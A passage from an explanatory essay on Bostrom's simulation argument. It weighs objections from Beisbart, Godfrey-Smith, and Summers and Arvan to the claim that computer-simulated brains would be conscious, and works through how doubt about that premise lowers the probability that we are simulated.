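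If only the players in these games are conscious, a billion games add no new minds to the world. Someone who plays for an hour has at most an hour of misleading experience, and only after forgetting that it is a game. Musk would need the characters to be conscious for simulated minds to outnumber the others. Gizmodo adds this step in its summary, saying that good enough simulations would probably be conscious, and acknowledges that this is partly a philosophical question.

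Steady improvement does not guarantee that games will reach every level we can name, because a technology that halves its distance to some limit every decade improves forever without passing the limit. Musk also assumes that civilisation will last and that people will keep wanting such games, which Bostrom leaves open in his first two alternatives.

### Beisbart's objection

The most direct criticism of Bostrom's use of likeness comes from the philosopher Claus Beisbart (2014), in *Are We Sims?*, who splits the premise about simulated brains in two:

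1. Matter with a suitable structure has human-like experiences.
2. If a computer simulates a brain very realistically, its hardware has a suitable structure.

Beisbart accepts the claim about matter for the sake of argument but doubts the claim about hardware. He considers only all-purpose computers, of which the von Neumann machine is the simplest, and asks in what sense a computer that simulates a brain resembles a brain.

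A brain simulation involves several kinds of model. The computer solves equations, but that doesn't make it like a brain. The equations describe an imagined brain, which may closely resemble a real one but doesn't physically exist. The computer may also show pictures of brain activity on a screen, but nobody thinks the screen is conscious. That leaves the hardware, which Beisbart argues does resemble the brain in one respect.

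Suppose the computer prints a line of numbers for each moment of simulated time. Each line describes one state of the imagined brain. We can pair it with the state of the computer just before it printed the line, and with the states of the real brain that fit the description. If the simulation is accurate, the computer states occur in the same order as the matching brain states. This match is real, and it lets scientists learn about brains by running the program.

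But the match is between the state of the whole computer and the state of the whole brain, and doesn't cover how the parts of either produce the next state. For example, in the net described earlier that detects whether exactly one of two neurons has fired, neurons C and D both excite neuron E. A von Neumann machine could simulate this net by keeping a 1 in place 31 of its memory if C has just fired and a 0 if it hasn't, and using places 32 and 33 in the same way for D and E.

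In the net, a spike from C acts on E directly, but the 1 in place 31 of the machine does nothing until an instruction sends it to the arithmetic part, and a later instruction puts a result in place 33. The instructions are physical parts of the machine that help cause the result, and nothing in the net corresponds to them. The machine may not even keep C's number in the same place from one moment to the next. Beisbart notes that if we run the program from different starting points to the same simulated moment, the hardware will probably be in different states when it prints the same line.

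He concludes that the resemblance between the computer and the brain is too weak to support the inference that the computer has experiences. Anyone who still wants to draw that inference has two options. The first is to say that the computer is conscious whenever it is in a state that matches a conscious brain state. But those states have little in common physically, and we don't normally expect such an artificial grouping to explain anything. The second is to say that only the computer's ordinary physical properties matter, but then a computer simulating a brain is much the same as one simulating a galaxy.

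| | Brain | Computer simulating a brain | Computer simulating a galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main parts | Neurons | Memory, control, arithmetic part | Memory, control, arithmetic part |
| What directly changes one part | Signals from thousands of other neurons | One instruction at a time | One instruction at a time |
| Whole states follow the brain's order | Yes | Yes | No |

If a computer simulating a brain has experiences because of the kind of physical thing it is, a computer simulating a galaxy should have them too. Their consciousness would then come from calculating, not from simulating a brain. Beisbart thinks this goes against the spirit of Bostrom's argument.

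He also considers the reply that the computer resembles the brain in two ways, because it simulates the brain and both compute. He answers that a match at one level of description and a match at another don't combine into a single, closer match.

### Whether software can preserve causal structure

A defender of Bostrom can answer that Beisbart looks for the brain's structure in the wrong place. On Chalmers's account of implementation, the computer only needs regions that would affect one another as the brain's parts do, whatever states they are in. Signals between those regions may pass through other components.

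We can test the simulated net by interfering with it. If we make C fire in the real net with an electrode, E fires one step later. If we change the number in place 31 from 0 to 1, the machine should put a 1 in place 33 at the next simulated step. Whether it always behaves like the net depends on the program. In normal operation C and D never fire together, so a programmer could calculate E by adding the numbers in places 31 and 32. This gives the right answer in every state that the net reaches on its own. But if we force both C and D to fire, the real E fires, while the program puts a 2 in place 33, which doesn't represent any state of E. A program that compares E's input with its threshold correctly puts a 1 there.

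So two programs can print the same lines but differ in whether they preserve the net's causal structure. The galaxy program doesn't preserve it at all, because no region of its memory responds to the others as E responds to C and D. This seems to me to answer the galaxy comparison well. The two computers have the same processor, but the contents of their memory are also physical and affect what each machine does next. Similarly, a sleeping brain and a waking one consist of the same neurons and differ mainly in activity.

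Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, develop this kind of answer. They distinguish a system that an observer can interpret as a simulation from one that really has the relevant organisation. A system has that organisation only if its states really differ from one another and the differences affect what it does, including when somebody disturbs it. They require the same of its internal mechanisms, not just its inputs and outputs, because a huge table of answers could produce the right outputs. They conclude that if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, any system that has it is conscious, whether or not people call it a simulation. They don't claim that every brain simulation, or any present computer, qualifies.

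Kanai and Ma also hold that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must say which relevant structure it lacks. Beisbart can answer that it lacks direct interaction between parts. He mentions Chalmers's account in a note and denies that a brain and a programmed computer meet it if we divide both into natural parts. A fixed place in memory for each neuron looks like a fairly natural part. If the machine keeps moving the numbers around, the region that corresponds to C is wherever C's number is, which is a much less natural part. Even with fixed places, every influence goes through the same processor.

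The integrated information theory of consciousness supports Beisbart's view. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that, on this theory, a physical computer would probably break up into many small parts with little causal structure rather than form one causal whole, whatever software it ran. Chandaria and colleagues similarly note that simulating a brain's feedback loops on a serial von Neumann machine does not give the machine the brain's causal structure. Kanai and Ma report a 2024 result by Findlay and colleagues that a stored-program computer can match another system's function completely and still differ from it in consciousness by the theory's standards.

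According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Chalmers asked defenders of the theory why a von Neumann machine could not be conscious, when it can implement the same automata that the theory uses to describe causal structure. Under the theory, the answer is that only the actual physical parts count, including inactive ones. The paper describes three systems with the same function and the same sequence of overall states but different causal structures and different scores for consciousness.

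The disagreement is therefore over whether the causal structure that matters is the pattern of what would change what or the physical route each influence takes. Beisbart shows that an ordinary computer does not copy the brain's physical routes, but he doesn't show that experience depends on them.

### Purpose-built hardware

Beisbart limits his objection to all-purpose computers. A civilisation could instead build a machine with one electronic device for each neuron and connect the devices as the neurons are connected. Beisbart allows that such hardware might resemble a brain closely enough to be conscious if substrate independence is true. Such a machine could also be conscious under integrated information theory, since *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious.

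Beisbart sets this hardware aside because it is harder to build, because researchers already simulate parts of brains on all-purpose machines, and because an ancestor-simulation also needs an environment, which will run on an all-purpose machine anyway. These points give reason to expect most brain simulations to run on all-purpose machines, but Bostrom doesn't need most of them to be conscious. The environment doesn't need to have experiences, so a simulator could connect brains on purpose-built hardware to a world simulated on an all-purpose machine.

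Such brains would take more resources, but perhaps not enough to matter. By Bostrom's figures, the planet-sized computer could run about 2 × 10¹² complete ancestor-simulations in a year even at the highest synapse-based estimate. If purpose-built hardware were a billion times less efficient, it could still run about 2,000. But it becomes less certain that anybody would build it, because scientists who only wanted to know what their ancestors did could use ordinary software and get the same printed output.

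### Timing, rhythm and analogue brains

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, doubts that silicon copies are as easy to make as this suggests. He thinks substrate independence is a matter of degree and that there isn't much of it. He also finds it unclear what "perfect" means when philosophers imagine a perfect simulation of a brain. If a replacement part takes a thousandth of a second longer than a neuron, it does something slightly different, and an experience that lasts slightly longer is also slightly different. He makes the same point about replacing neurons one at a time, which would also change the person's behaviour, at first only in tiny ways.

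Godfrey-Smith's more specific reason to care about millisecond timing comes from the neuroscientist Bruno van Swinderen, who studies flies. On van Swinderen's view, brains combine spikes with slower electrical rhythms that spread over large areas. The rhythms make neurons more or less ready to fire, and the spikes affect the rhythms in return. A neuron may belong to one group of cells if it fires at one moment and to another group if it fires slightly later.

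A computer can represent such a rhythm by rapidly writing the right values to a grid of memory locations. Godfrey-Smith objects that this doesn't produce the rhythm. In a brain, the small currents of a thousand cells add up because they flow at the same time. A serial machine can calculate the thousand currents one after another without any combined current flowing through it. He thinks a simulated brain would need a physical version of the process, with the right kind of relations between its parts.

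Bostrom could treat rhythms as he treats chemicals. If rhythms affect experience only by making spikes more or less likely, a program can include that effect as a number. He and Godfrey-Smith disagree about whether rhythms also matter in their own right, and the evidence doesn't yet settle the question. Godfrey-Smith calls his own view a bet and admits he can't show that substrate independence is false. His main claim is that we have no positive reason to believe in it.

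Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, raise the related worry that brains are analogue. They cite findings that the size of a spike can matter, as well as whether it occurs, and that neurons influence one another through electric fields. They point out that a digital thermometer can simulate the mercury in an old one, but nothing inside it expands. By itself, this is a weak objection to Bostrom, because a digital machine can track a smoothly varying quantity more precisely than a noisy brain can use it.

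Their stronger point depends on panpsychism, the view that consciousness, or something from which it arises, is a basic property of matter, like mass or charge. If that is true, a machine might need to use those properties in the right way to have experiences like ours, and digital calculation might not use them that way. Summers and Arvan don't commit themselves to panpsychism, but they argue that it is a serious enough possibility that Bostrom can't dismiss its consequences without argument.

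If they are right, one kind of simulation remains possible, in which real brains sit in tanks and a computer supplies their sensations. But each simulated life would then need a living brain, and Godfrey-Smith points out that somebody would have to feed it. Summers and Arvan add that people who choose virtual worlds mostly choose exciting ones. Few would pick an ordinary life with its boredom, illness and grief, so we shouldn't expect large numbers of brains in tanks to be living lives like ours.

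### Physics outside the simulation

All these objections rely on what we know about brains and computers. Bostrom notes that if we live in a simulation, the physics of the universe that contains the computer may or may not resemble the physics we observe. A defender can therefore reply that we don't know what the simulators' machines are like. Those machines may not have a separate memory and processor, and they may easily produce large rhythms. Even if no computer we could build would be conscious, we could still be living in a simulation.

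This reply leaves open the possibility that we are simulated, but it weakens the argument that we probably are. Bostrom uses our physics both to estimate the computing power of planets and to justify expecting anybody to reach a posthuman stage. If the outside world could be like anything, we lose those reasons. Ancestor-simulations also imply some similarity between the two worlds, because the simulators are copying people like their own ancestors, who had brains. The simulators presumably learned about those brains from the physics of their own world.

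Godfrey-Smith makes much the same complaint about simulation arguments in general. They are interesting because they are meant to show, from our own picture of the world, that we are probably simulated. They lose much of their force when a defender says "who knows?" about the simulators' motives or methods. He adds that if we are simulated, the simulators may have given us false memories as well as a false world, and then we can't trust the background knowledge we used to guess what they would do. He concludes that we can't reason from there to any definite probability, though he doesn't claim that the hypothesis refutes itself.

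### How doubt about the premise limits the conclusion

Bostrom's three alternatives cover every possibility only if his premise is true. If simulated brains have no experiences, humankind may survive and run a great many ancestor-simulations, and almost everyone with experiences like ours will still be living in the original world. Anyone who doubts the premise should therefore assign some probability to this fourth case.

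Suppose you are 30% confident that simulated brains of the kind people would run have experiences, and you think that if they do, there is a 50% chance that civilisations run very many of them. If both things were true, almost everyone would be in a simulation, so you should be about 15% confident (0.3 × 0.5) that you are in one. The remaining 85% is made up of a 70% chance that simulated brains feel nothing and a 15% chance that they could have experiences but hardly anyone runs them.

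The calculation leaves out brains in tanks and assumes we can treat the two judgements separately. The table shows how the answer changes with the starting figures. The rows with one third follow Bostrom's suggestion of dividing belief evenly among his alternatives.

| Confidence that simulated brains have experiences | Chance that many are run, if they do | Confidence that you are simulated |
|---|---|---|
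| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | One third | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | One third | 0.30 |

The last column can never exceed the first. Faster computers, or certainty that our descendants will want ancestor-simulations, could raise the middle column to 1, but someone with 0.3 in the first column would still have 0.3 in the last.

Many experts would start much higher than 0.3. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts how likely it is that computer systems capable of experience are possible in principle. The median answer was 90%, and the most common was 100%. Some cited gradual replacement, and others found it parochial to think only non-digital materials could support consciousness. But "possible in principle" covers purpose-built hardware and any design anyone might ever invent. Someone could give 90% to that and much less to the claim that ordinary software simulations of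 brains have experiences, which is closer to what the first column measures.

The middle column also deserves some doubt. Godfrey-Smith asks why anyone would make so many complete simulations of lives like ours. A research project would more naturally cover a small region and a short time, and making people suffer through real-seeming lives for fun would be sadistic. Bostrom's second alternative already allows for a lack of interest in such simulations, so this is a reason to give less weight to his third alternative, but not an objection to his claim that one of the three is true. Godfrey-Smith doesn't take seriously the possibility that we are simulated. He reports that Chalmers gives scenarios like this a probability of about 25%.

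The figure of 0.15 also depends on giving no extra weight to hypotheses with more observers. Some philosophers think such hypotheses should get extra weight, because you are more likely to exist if there are more people for you to be. Suppose that, if simulated brains have experiences and many are run, there are 1,000 simulated histories for each original one. Weighting each possibility by its number of people raises your confidence that you are simulated from 0.15 to over 0.99. The same rule raises your confidence that simulated brains have experiences from 0.3 to over 0.99 without any study of brains or computers, which is a good reason to distrust it. Bostrom's indifference principle doesn't include this rule. It applies to how you divide your belief among the people you might be, once you know how many there are, and leaves open which theory of consciousness is true.
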